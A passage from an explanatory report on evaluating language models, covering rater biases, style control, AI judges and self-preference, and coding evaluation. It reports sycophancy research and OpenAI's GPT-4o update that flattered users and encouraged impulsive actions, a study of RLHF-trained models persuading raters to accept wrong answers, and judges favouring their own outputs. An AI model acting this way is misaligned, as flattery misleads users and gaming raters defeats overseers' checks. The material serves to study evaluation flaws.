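Measuring a small group's preferences also takes many votes. In later data from the Prolific panel, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* counts 2,998 votes from Republicans on 15 models. That is about 29 votes for each of the 105 pairs of models, so a win rate calculated directly from them would have a margin of error of about ±18 points. Petrova and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information between groups, which narrows these margins but relies on the groups being similar in some respects.

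## Finding and correcting bias in human ratings

More votes make a win rate more precise, but they do not remove bias, which is the consistent influence of something other than the quality an evaluator wants to measure. If customers asked which of two letters is more accurate tend to pick the longer one, the win rate will still favor longer letters after another thousand votes.

The most reliable way to find a bias is to change the suspected feature, keep the rest of the answer the same and see whether the votes change. Many published estimates of bias instead come from correlations in existing votes, where length, formatting and quality often rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

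### Length

A long answer looks thorough at a glance, but checking whether the extra text is useful takes time. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on practising lawyers, who compared answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers to three levels of quality, and the better answer was almost always the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 pairs again, after the researchers had rewritten the worse answer to be longer than the better one. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

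To estimate how much of the original lead came from length, Yang and colleagues assume that length helped the better answer before the switch as much as it hurt it afterwards. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point lead. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. The estimate also includes any real benefit of the extra text, because the model wrote the longer versions from scratch and may have added useful analysis.

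For a cleaner test, an editor can pad some answers with sentences that only repeat what is already there. Raters then choose between the original and the padded version. With 200 independent votes, a win rate above 57% for the padded versions would be good evidence of bias. Even 50% would be a bad sign, since a careful reader should prefer the original.

### Formatting and confident tone

Readers notice bold text and headings before they read a sentence. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured the association between formatting and winning on Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. In 127,092 votes, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the models, length, other formatting and language. Between two otherwise equal models, that would raise the win rate from 50%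 to 52.6%.

The association was much weaker in longer conversations. It was 15.8% when the user had sent one message before voting and 3.1% when they had sent several. People who keep talking to a model may read more closely, but they may also differ from other users in other ways, because they chose to continue.

The effect of formatting on ratings is easy to test, because a program can strip the bolding and heading styles from an answer without changing a word. How strongly raters prefer the formatted version measures the advantage that formatting alone can give.

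Confident wording can make a claim's writer seem knowledgeable. There is less direct evidence on how this affects votes, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) offers a useful design. Participants saw a scientific finding written by a person and a language model's rewording of it, in random order, and judged which one expressed the claim more confidently. This doesn't measure which version they preferred.

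An evaluator could first confirm that "the filter may reduce noise" and "the filter reduces noise" differ in tone, then ask a separate group of raters which answer they would rather receive. Some of the claims should be false. If raters prefer the confident version of a false claim more often, tone is helping errors get past them.

### Agreement with the rater

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when an independent judgment would be more useful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations.

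In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy across four assistants, which they created by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. An "objective" assistant put accuracy before agreement, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no such instructions. When a user repeatedly argued for a different answer, the objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

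The researchers then randomly assigned people to the assistants. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, and in the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The instructions may have changed the assistant's manner as well as how often it disagreed, so disagreement may not explain the whole difference.

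The two sycophantic assistants did not score significantly higher than the baseline. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that ratings rose as answers went from critical to affirmative, then fell when answers became flattering. Raters may therefore dislike disagreement more than they like flattery.

Evaluators can test for this bias by asking raters for their opinion on the topic before showing them the answers. Suppose an answer in favour of a four-day working week gets 70% of votes from people who support the idea and 40% from people who oppose it. Both groups read the same two answers, so most of the 30-point gap probably comes from raters preferring the answer they agree with.

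### Apparent sourcing

Citations suggest that someone has checked a claim, and readers can see them much faster than they can open them. In *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Researchers who vote on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, in which the raters had access to the cited sources. Answers whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse were 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, but answers with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 points less likely to win. The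 raters, questions and statistical methods all differed from those in *Search Arena*, so access to the sources may not explain why the results differed.

The evaluator can replace an answer's citations with real papers on another topic and leave the text unchanged. If the answer's win rate hardly falls, the raters are not checking the sources.

### Order and fatigue

When two answers seem equally good, people may choose one because of its position without noticing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

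Position bias does not appear everywhere. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that the first model of each pair won 49.94% of the votes, whereas Arena found a preference for the left in one kind of vote. If the evaluator has randomised the sides, counting the votes for each side is enough to test for the bias. In 500 independent votes, more than 272 or fewer than 228 for the left would be unlikely by chance.

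Tired raters may read less and rely more on cues such as length. The closest evidence comes from Wu's experiment on attention. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. Four times each, they had to explain their choice on a page that instead showed the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 people missed all four. Some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Such preferences can apparently be quite weak, but Wu did not measure whether attention declined during the session.

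An evaluator can measure rater fatigue by inserting test pairs at random points in a session. In each test pair, one answer has an obvious error, such as a wrong date. If raters catch 90% of these errors in the first quarter of a session and 60% in the last, the sessions are too long. Each rater should also see the pairs in a different random order, so that the same pairs do not always come last.

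### Style control

If it is too late to rerun a comparison, the evaluator can try to correct for style statistically. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a method called style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression. For one feature, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly the votes follow it. The calculation has four steps:

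1. For each comparison, divide the difference between the two lengths by their sum. This makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.
2. Divide the result by its standard deviation across all comparisons to get z. Do the same for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each of which has its own γ.
3. Find the values of β and γ that make the recorded votes most probable.
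4. Rank the models by β alone.

Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes. The natural logarithm of the odds is ln(0.64 / 0.36), or 0.575. A's answers typically have 600 tokens and B's have 400, so the relative difference is 200 / 1,000, or 0.2. If that is one standard deviation, z is 1. LMSYS found a length coefficient γ of 0.249, so length accounts for γ × z, or 0.249, of the 0.575. The remaining 0.326 corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, so A's lead falls from 100 Elo points to 57.

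The regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of the models only because the length gap varies between prompts. If A's answers were always 50% longer than B's, no number of votes could show whether people preferred A itself or just its longer answers. Even with plenty of variation, 500 votes would leave a margin of error of about ±0.18 on γ, so a small test allows only a rough correction.

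On Chatbot Arena, style control moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 10th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. The changes were much larger on the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, where style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. *Sentiment Control* describes how Arena has since extended the method to emoji and to positive or negative tone.

The results of a style adjustment also depend on which features are included and how they are scaled. In the LMSYS analysis, length was by far the strongest style feature, and the three formatting features had coefficients of 0.031 or less. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was stronger than length. The two sets of coefficients are not directly comparable, because LMSYS used relative differences and Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute ones. An evaluator who publishes an adjusted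 ranking should therefore publish the exact features too.

### Whether style is part of quality

The main objection to style control is that useful detail and clear formatting are part of what makes an answer good. A customer may prefer the longer of two letters because it explains the delay, and γ combines that reason with a general preference for long text. LMSYS acknowledged the problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If half of the length effect in the worked case came from useful detail, A's adjusted win rate should be 61% instead of 58%.

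Some of the Compar:IA results support the objection. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones, which would make sense if people want a complete answer but little beyond that. Code blocks were associated with more wins in programming requests and fewer in writing requests. Raters who liked formatting in general would be more likely to reward it in both kinds of request. The evidence on code blocks is tentative because the researchers sorted the requests with simple keyword rules they had not validated.

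Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, whereas it might have raised it if style were mostly a distraction from ability. Each change could be due to chance. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 when length and language were also controlled for. These benchmarks do not test whether an answer is pleasant or easy to read, so the comparison cannot show which ranking better reflects what users need.

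The reply to the objection is that the two rankings measure different things, since the adjusted one estimates how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both. The unadjusted win rate is more relevant to a company that will send letters exactly as the model writes them, and the adjusted one to a company that will impose its own format. The second company would do better still to give both models its format and a length limit, then collect new votes.

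### Wrong answers that convince raters

Style control cannot correct for errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training on human feedback makes such errors more common. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

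- For reading comprehension, one version of the training used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens.
- For programming, the model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program.

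Training the model made people approve more of its answers but hardly made the answers more accurate. With the Arena-based reward, approval of reading answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the answers before and 70.2% after. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of programs people misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

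A later re-examination on the conference's blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received no passage. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared.

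The re-examination covered only the reading task with the Arena-based reward and did not repeat the human study. When its researchers went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the original pattern did not return, so the shortened passages may not be the whole explanation. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that people with little time cannot check long articles either.

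The 2024 study is now weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. Its human results still show that people can accept wrong answers from one model far more often than from another. Suppose two models are each wrong half the time, and raters approve 47% of one model's wrong answers and 70% of the other's. If raters approve both models' correct answers at the same rate, the second model's overall approval rate will be about 12 points higher, although it is no more accurate.

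### Experts, lay raters and tools

Experienced raters can still be biased. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience, and response length still changed many of their choices. The researchers who vote on *SciArena* seem less affected, with a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in *Search Arena*. When Hou and colleagues also accounted for citations and content, they found no significant effect of length on these researchers' votes.

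Experts and lay raters may also judge different things. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants did not find answers that experts had labelled "perfect" significantly easier to act on than other answers. Correct advice is of limited use if the reader cannot follow it, but ratings of how easy advice is to follow do not measure whether it is correct.

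Raters who can run code or look up a source are more likely to find hidden errors, but they have to use these tools well. The students in the programming experiment could write tests and run the programs, but still misjudged nearly half of the programs after training. In the pilot study, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

An evaluator can measure what tools or expertise add by planting errors in answers and seeing which raters catch them. Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance* to compare crowd workers, experts and language models. To test tools, an evaluator could give them to a randomly chosen half of the raters. If the tools raise the share of errors caught from 40% to 80%, they are probably worth the extra time. If they make little difference, the evaluator should not rely on these raters to find errors.

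### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

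The tests before the launch had generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and decided to launch.

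The update reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over concerns about such behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

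The A/B test may have accurately measured what users liked, since people can like a model that is bad for them. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI did not say how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case cannot show how much weight a vague doubt deserves. The doubt could still have prompted a specific test, such as having two users on opposite sides of an argument each ask the model who is right. If it agrees with both, it is probably sycophantic, even if both users like its answers.

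### Telling bias from taste

A preference for long answers is not always a bias. A beginner may want every step explained, while an experienced developer wants only the command, and both can be right about what helps them. Whether a preference is a bias also depends on what the ratings are used to claim. Customers' liking for bold text would bias a test of accuracy, but it is a legitimate result in a test of which letters customers prefer.

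One way to tell whether raters were misled or have a real preference is to give them the information they missed and let them choose again. If someone picks an answer for its citations, then changes their mind on learning that the citations are irrelevant, the presence of citations misled them. If someone still prefers a longer answer after carefully rereading it, they probably want more explanation.

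Ordinary style control uses a single γ for everyone, so it can hide such differences. Suppose the length coefficient is 0.5 for beginners and −0.1 for experienced developers. An equal mix of the two would give an estimate of about 0.2. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates a separate length coefficient for each rater and an average across all raters. With only 20 votes per rater, the margin of error on each rater's coefficient would be about ±0.9 without information from other raters. Estimating a length coefficient for each of a few predefined groups is therefore more useful in a small test.

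## Using AI judges and written criteria in place of human raters

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. Evaluators use AI judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* puts the cost of a judgment at about $0.001 with a cheap model and $0.015 with a stronger one, so 10,000 comparisons would cost $10 to $150. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) paid about $2,260 for expert annotations of 640 research reports in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, or roughly $3.50 each, though the reports were much longer than Soumik's examples. An AI judge can also rescore every answer the next day if the evaluator changes the criteria.

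An evaluator can ask a judge for three kinds of verdict:

- A pairwise choice. The judge reads two letters to Mrs Okafor about her piano and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- A score against a rubric. The judge reads one letter and decides whether it meets each criterion on a list.
- A comparison with a reference answer. The judge sees an answer known to be right and decides whether the new one agrees with it. If the reference is "North, £48,000", a judge can accept "the North branch, down forty-eight thousand pounds", which an exact match would fail.

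An AI judge falls between a human vote and an automatic check. It can apply the same instructions to any number of answers, as a check can, but it follows no fixed rule, so its verdict can change with the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. When it compares an answer with a short factual reference, it does almost the same job as a check. A judge that only has to choose the better of two letters is closer to a human voter, although it will never have to use the letter.

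### From a rubric item to a score

"The letter is helpful" is a poor rubric item because two readers can understand it differently. A better item is "The letter tells the recipient whom to call", with instructions for the judge to answer yes if the letter gives a name or a phone number and no if it only invites the recipient to get in touch.

The evaluator then has to add up the verdicts. In *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents create 3D scenes, major items have a weight of 3, secondary items 2 and details 1. The score is:

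Score = 100 × (total weight of the items with a yes) / (total weight of all items)

The table applies these weights to one letter.

| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear that 23 May replaces 2 May | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| The letter gives a reason for the delay | 2 | No | 0 |
| The letter apologises | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The letter tells her whom to call | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Total | 8 | | 6 |

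The letter scores 75. A letter that failed only the first item would still score 62.5, so it helps to report both a model's average score and how often it meets every item. In *BlenderWorld*, GPT-6 Astra had an average rubric score of 87.3 but met every item on only 42.2% of tasks.

Fang and colleagues had language models draft the rubrics and other models look for counterexamples, which are good results that a rubric item would fail or bad ones it would pass. They then fixed the rubrics before scoring anything. A person writing a rubric for letters can test it the same way on a few letters that fall just short of good.

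### Validating a judge

Before relying on a judge, the evaluator should compare it with people on the task in question:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs from the planned comparison and have at least two people vote on each pair without knowing which model wrote what. Use one half of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and keep the other half for the final test.
2. Show each pair to the judge twice, with the answers in both orders. If it changes its choice, record a tie, and report how often this happens.
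3. Calculate how often the judge agrees with one person, and how often two people agree with each other on the same pairs.
4. Repeat the calculation for close pairs, such as those on which people disagreed or found the choice difficult.
5. See which model benefits when the judge and the people disagree.

The third step should measure the judge and the human raters against the same standard, because a judge agrees more often with a majority than with an individual. Suppose each rater independently picks the generally preferred answer 80% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 68% of pairs. A judge that is as good as one rater will also agree with a single rater 68% of the time, but with the majority of three raters 74% of the time. An evaluator who compared the 74% with the 68% would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than a person.

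Ties also affect the comparison, because a given rate of agreement is more impressive with three options than with two. The best judge in Soumik's tests agreed with the labels 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common options, such as A, B and a tie.

The fifth step is needed because a judge can agree with people on most pairs and still favor the wrong model overall. Suppose people prefer model A in 52% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 83% of all pairs. If its mistakes affect both models' wins at the same rate, it will give A a win rate of about 51%. If it makes all its mistakes on pairs that A should have won, it will give A only 35%. *DSArena* (2026), which compares models on data-science reports, therefore tests three AI judges on the same 500 comparisons. It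 measures both how often each judge agrees with the human vote and how closely the ranking from the judge's votes matches the ranking from people's votes.

Swapping the order of the answers catches only position bias, which is often small. In Soumik's tests, position had an effect of at most 0.04 on judges' choices, while style had an effect of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Length had no consistent effect. Three models tended to favour longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favour shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University changed how answers were presented. The judges reversed 28.6% of their choices on average across five features of presentation.

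These models are now old, but an evaluator can easily repeat the test on a newer judge by giving it the same padded and reformatted answers that reveal these biases in people.

### The BlenderWorld judges

Fang and colleagues validated their judges on 150 pairs of 3D creations, each reviewed by three people. They dropped the three pairs on which the reviewers gave three different verdicts (A, B and a tie), and compared each judge with the majority on the other 147. They called a pair close if the average scores from the three AI judges were less than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. The last column in the table is calculated from their figures.

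| Judge | All 147 pairs | 70 close pairs | Other 77 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83% | 69% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 59% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 56% | 96% |

The three judges are almost equally good on the easier pairs, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the close ones. An evaluator comparing two recent versions of a leading model will mostly have close pairs, and should expect a figure nearer 69% than 83%. The 69% comes from only 70 pairs, which gives a 95% interval from about 57% to 78%. It also applies to 3D scenes, where a judge has to work from rendered images and project files, so it is not an estimate for letters or code.

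The scores combine a rubric with ratings from 1 to 10 for qualities such as realism and lighting. GPT-5.6 Terra's rubric scores alone agreed with people on 73% of all pairs and 51% of close ones, compared with 80% and 64% for the ratings alone. One likely reason for the rubric's lower agreement is that two scenes can meet the same rubric items and tie, even if people clearly prefer one. Fang and colleagues counted such a tie as a disagreement.

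The analysis does not include how often two individual reviewers agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the judges could have improved. It also does not separate pairs that include work by OpenAI's models, although GPT-5.6 Terra and the benchmark's top-ranked agent, GPT-6 Astra, are both OpenAI models.

### Judges on long documents

Most earlier tests of AI judges used answers of a few hundred tokens. LongJudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen, Dong and colleagues, has 1,944 test cases with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The outputs include research reports, scientific surveys, fiction, long chains of reasoning and clinical reviews, all with expert labels. The benchmark tested each judge with a rubric, a reference, both or neither. When the task was to choose between two texts, the judge received them in both orders.

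For one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best kind of help depended on the task. The average excludes fiction.

| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 59% | 72% | 68% | 71% |
| Deciding whether long reasoning ends in the right answer | 60% | 56% | 89% | 81% |
| Ranking surveys by content | 78% | 61% | 74% | 63% |
| Choosing the more insightful clinical review | 46% | 39% | 48% | 44% |
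| Average | 60% | 58% | 67% | 64% |

A reference helped the judge most on tasks with a right answer. For the surveys, the judge did best without any help, and for clinical insight no form of help made it useful. A rubric sometimes lowered accuracy, possibly because it can direct the judge's attention to things that experts did not base their ranking on. Evaluators should therefore validate the judge with the exact instructions and materials it will have in the real test.

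Letting a judge reason for longer did not always help either. Without a rubric or reference, Qwen3-32B averaged 53% accuracy when it answered directly and 47% when it thought first. A judge that gives two reports the same score is counted as wrong whenever the experts preferred one of them, so on some tasks an accuracy below 50% can reflect too many ties rather than choices worse than guessing. The judges date from no later than early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

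### The dispute over self-preference

An AI judge shows self-preference if it favours an answer because it wrote that answer. This bias would distort any comparison that includes the judge's own answers.

In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. This is a relative increase, so the judges' actual rate depends on the human rate. If humans choose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the model chooses its own in 68%. If humans choose them in 30%, the model chooses them in 51%. Arena's summary of the study omits both rates, the list of judges and the treatment of ties, so evaluators cannot use the figure to correct a win rate.

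A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Human votes are a reasonable baseline because they allow for this, provided voters can recognise better answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses expert ratings for the same purpose, which is safer when ordinary readers would miss mistakes. But a difference between a judge's ratings and people's does not show why they differ. A model that writes in tidy lists may also rate tidy lists highly, and would then favour any other model that writes them.

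Other studies use a panel of AI judges as the baseline, with conflicting results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured itself, including some whose answers were among the weakest. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no such effect. The one judge that scored its own summaries stayed within 1.5 points of the other three judges' consensus, whereas a judge's score for a model typically differed from the others' by 5.5 to 6 points. The summaries in each comparison had similar lengths, which may have removed one reason for a judge to favour its own. According to the paper, its design could also miss small effects.

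Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test of self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's choice of its own answer as legitimate when the answer is right and harmful when it is wrong. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with "gold" judgments from a panel of other models.

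Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such tests still lack a proper baseline. A model that gets a question wrong will often be bad at judging other answers to it too, and may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. They therefore show the judge the same right answer twice, once against its own wrong answer and once against another model's wrong answer:

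Self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers to reading questions 35.3% of the time. It voted for other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time, and subtracting this baseline leaves only 6.5 points of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, and found that the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. No self-preference remained in 44% of the experiments, and about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

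The remaining self-preference was larger for some stronger models. On a set of open-ended requests, it rose from about zero for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 11.9 points for a version 64 times as large. Since Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly models from 2025 or earlier, their average may understate self-preference in current models.

Their design cannot show that a judge recognises its own writing, because a model that wrongly calculates 36 may vote for 36 after making the same mistake again, and reject another model's wrong answer of 51 as clearly wrong. The table compares the designs.

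| Comparison | What it allows for | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes for its own answers against human votes (Arena) | Better answers, if voters recognise them | Self-preference, taste in style and poor judgment |
| Judge's ranking of its own answer against other judges' (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*) | Better answers, if the other judges recognise them | Self-preference and the judge's individual taste |
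| Votes for its own right and wrong answers (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | Correctness | Self-preference and poor judgment on hard questions |
| Votes for its own and another model's wrong answers (Roytburg and colleagues) | Correctness and poor judgment on hard questions | Recognition, taste in style and repeated mistakes |

The cause matters less to someone choosing a judge, because a model that judges its own answers against a competitor's can gain an advantage even without self-preference. Suppose models A and B are equally good and differ on 40 questions, with A alone right on 20 and B alone right on the other 20. If A is the judge, it might pick the right answer 95% of the time on questions it can solve, but only 65% of the time on questions it can't. A would then win 19 of the first 20 questions and 7 of the others, for a win rate of 65% instead of 50%. It would accept any other model's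 wrong answers just as often, so the baseline used by Roytburg and colleagues would put its self-preference at zero.

The safest choice is a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google warns in its guidance on auditing judges that they may score related models more highly. If every suitable judge is related to a model in the comparison, the evaluator can use judges from several developers and publish the win rate from each.

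### Arena's AutoEval scores

A reward model can also serve as the judge, in place of a general-purpose model. Arena trained one on millions of its visitors' votes to produce its AutoEval scores, introduced in July 2026. Arena uses these scores to give a new model a provisional place on the leaderboard in under an hour, and updates them once enough people have voted.

To score a new model, Arena samples real prompts for which visitors have already compared two answers. The new model answers each prompt, and its answer replaces one of the two. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new one. Arena then combines these estimated votes with human votes on the other models, using its normal ranking method.

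Arena tested this by training a reward model on data through April 2026 and using it to score the models released afterwards. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later ranking from human votes, where 1 is a perfect match. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. A 10-point gap is small, corresponding to a win rate of 51.4%.

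This accuracy is for averages over many prompts, where errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it does not mean that the reward model is right about nine out of ten individual pairs. Arena reports only that the model predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and does not give the model's actual accuracy on those votes.

Arena also acknowledges that people's expectations change and that differences between models are becoming subtler, so it has to keep training the reward model on recent votes. A model with an unfamiliar style would be a harder test for the reward model than another version of a familiar model. Even a perfectly accurate AutoEval score would only predict what Arena's visitors would choose.

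### When a judge can replace people

An AI judge is good enough for routine work if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and its errors do not favour one model. A company could use it to reject the worst of 20 versions of a letter-writing system, or to repeat a test after every update. People should still compare the last two or three versions, because their answers are likely to be close in quality. The company should also validate the judge again when the requests or the models change.

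An evaluator can get a more precise result by combining many AI judgments with a small human sample. Suppose a judge prefers model A in 62% of 5,000 pairs. On a random 300 of these pairs, people prefer A in 55% and the judge prefers A in 61%. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by 6 points, and the corrected win rate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

How much the extra AI judgments help depends on how often the judge and the people agree on individual pairs. If they agree on 90% of the 300 pairs, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of about ±3.7 points, as precise as about 700 human votes. If they agree on only 75%, the margin is about ±5.6 points, the same as from the 300 human votes alone, so the AI judgments add no precision with this simple correction.

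Corrections of this kind do not remove errors that people also make. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 70% of a trained model's wrong answers about long passages. A judge that reproduced all their verdicts would agree with them perfectly and accept the same wrong answers. Training on human votes can teach a judge these errors, and validating it against similar votes will not reveal them.

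The human sample therefore has to suit the claim. To support a claim that the letters are accurate, the sample should come from people who have the original booking and enough time to compare it with each letter. The evaluator can also test the judge with planted errors, just as they can test human raters.

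## Evaluating programming

Programming suits automatic checks better than most kinds of work, but tests still cover only some inputs and some qualities of the code. Suppose a model adds online booking to a company's website. Tests can show that the page saves a booking for 3–6 March and refuses a second one for the same room on those dates. But if the code sends whatever a visitor types straight to the database, someone could delete every booking by typing a database command into the name field, even if the code passes every test with ordinary names.

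Other programs can check some of what tests leave out, but a person has to judge the rest. Linters flag untidy or error-prone code, and security scanners look for known unsafe patterns.

| Quality | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Line length, number of branches, missing comments | Whether another developer can follow the code |
| Fit with the codebase | Build and style rules, files changed | Whether the change belongs where the model put it |
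| Security | Known unsafe patterns | Whether the right people can see the right bookings |
| Interface | Whether pages load and buttons respond | Whether customers find the form easy to use |

Code can work and still be unsafe. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an experiment by Pearce and colleagues in which roughly 40% of the completions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. The experiment used situations where security mattered, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary code is vulnerable, let alone code from current models.

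A developer's decision to merge a change, meaning to add it to the project's main code, does not prove that the change is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen improved performance on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had achieved anything. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that many merged AI changes added linter warnings, often while removing old ones. Maintainers merged some changes with security warnings without any visible discussion. They may have had good reasons, since scanners can raise false alarms.

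### METR's study of maintainers' decisions

The most direct comparison of tests with developers' judgment is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which METR published in March 2026. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code.

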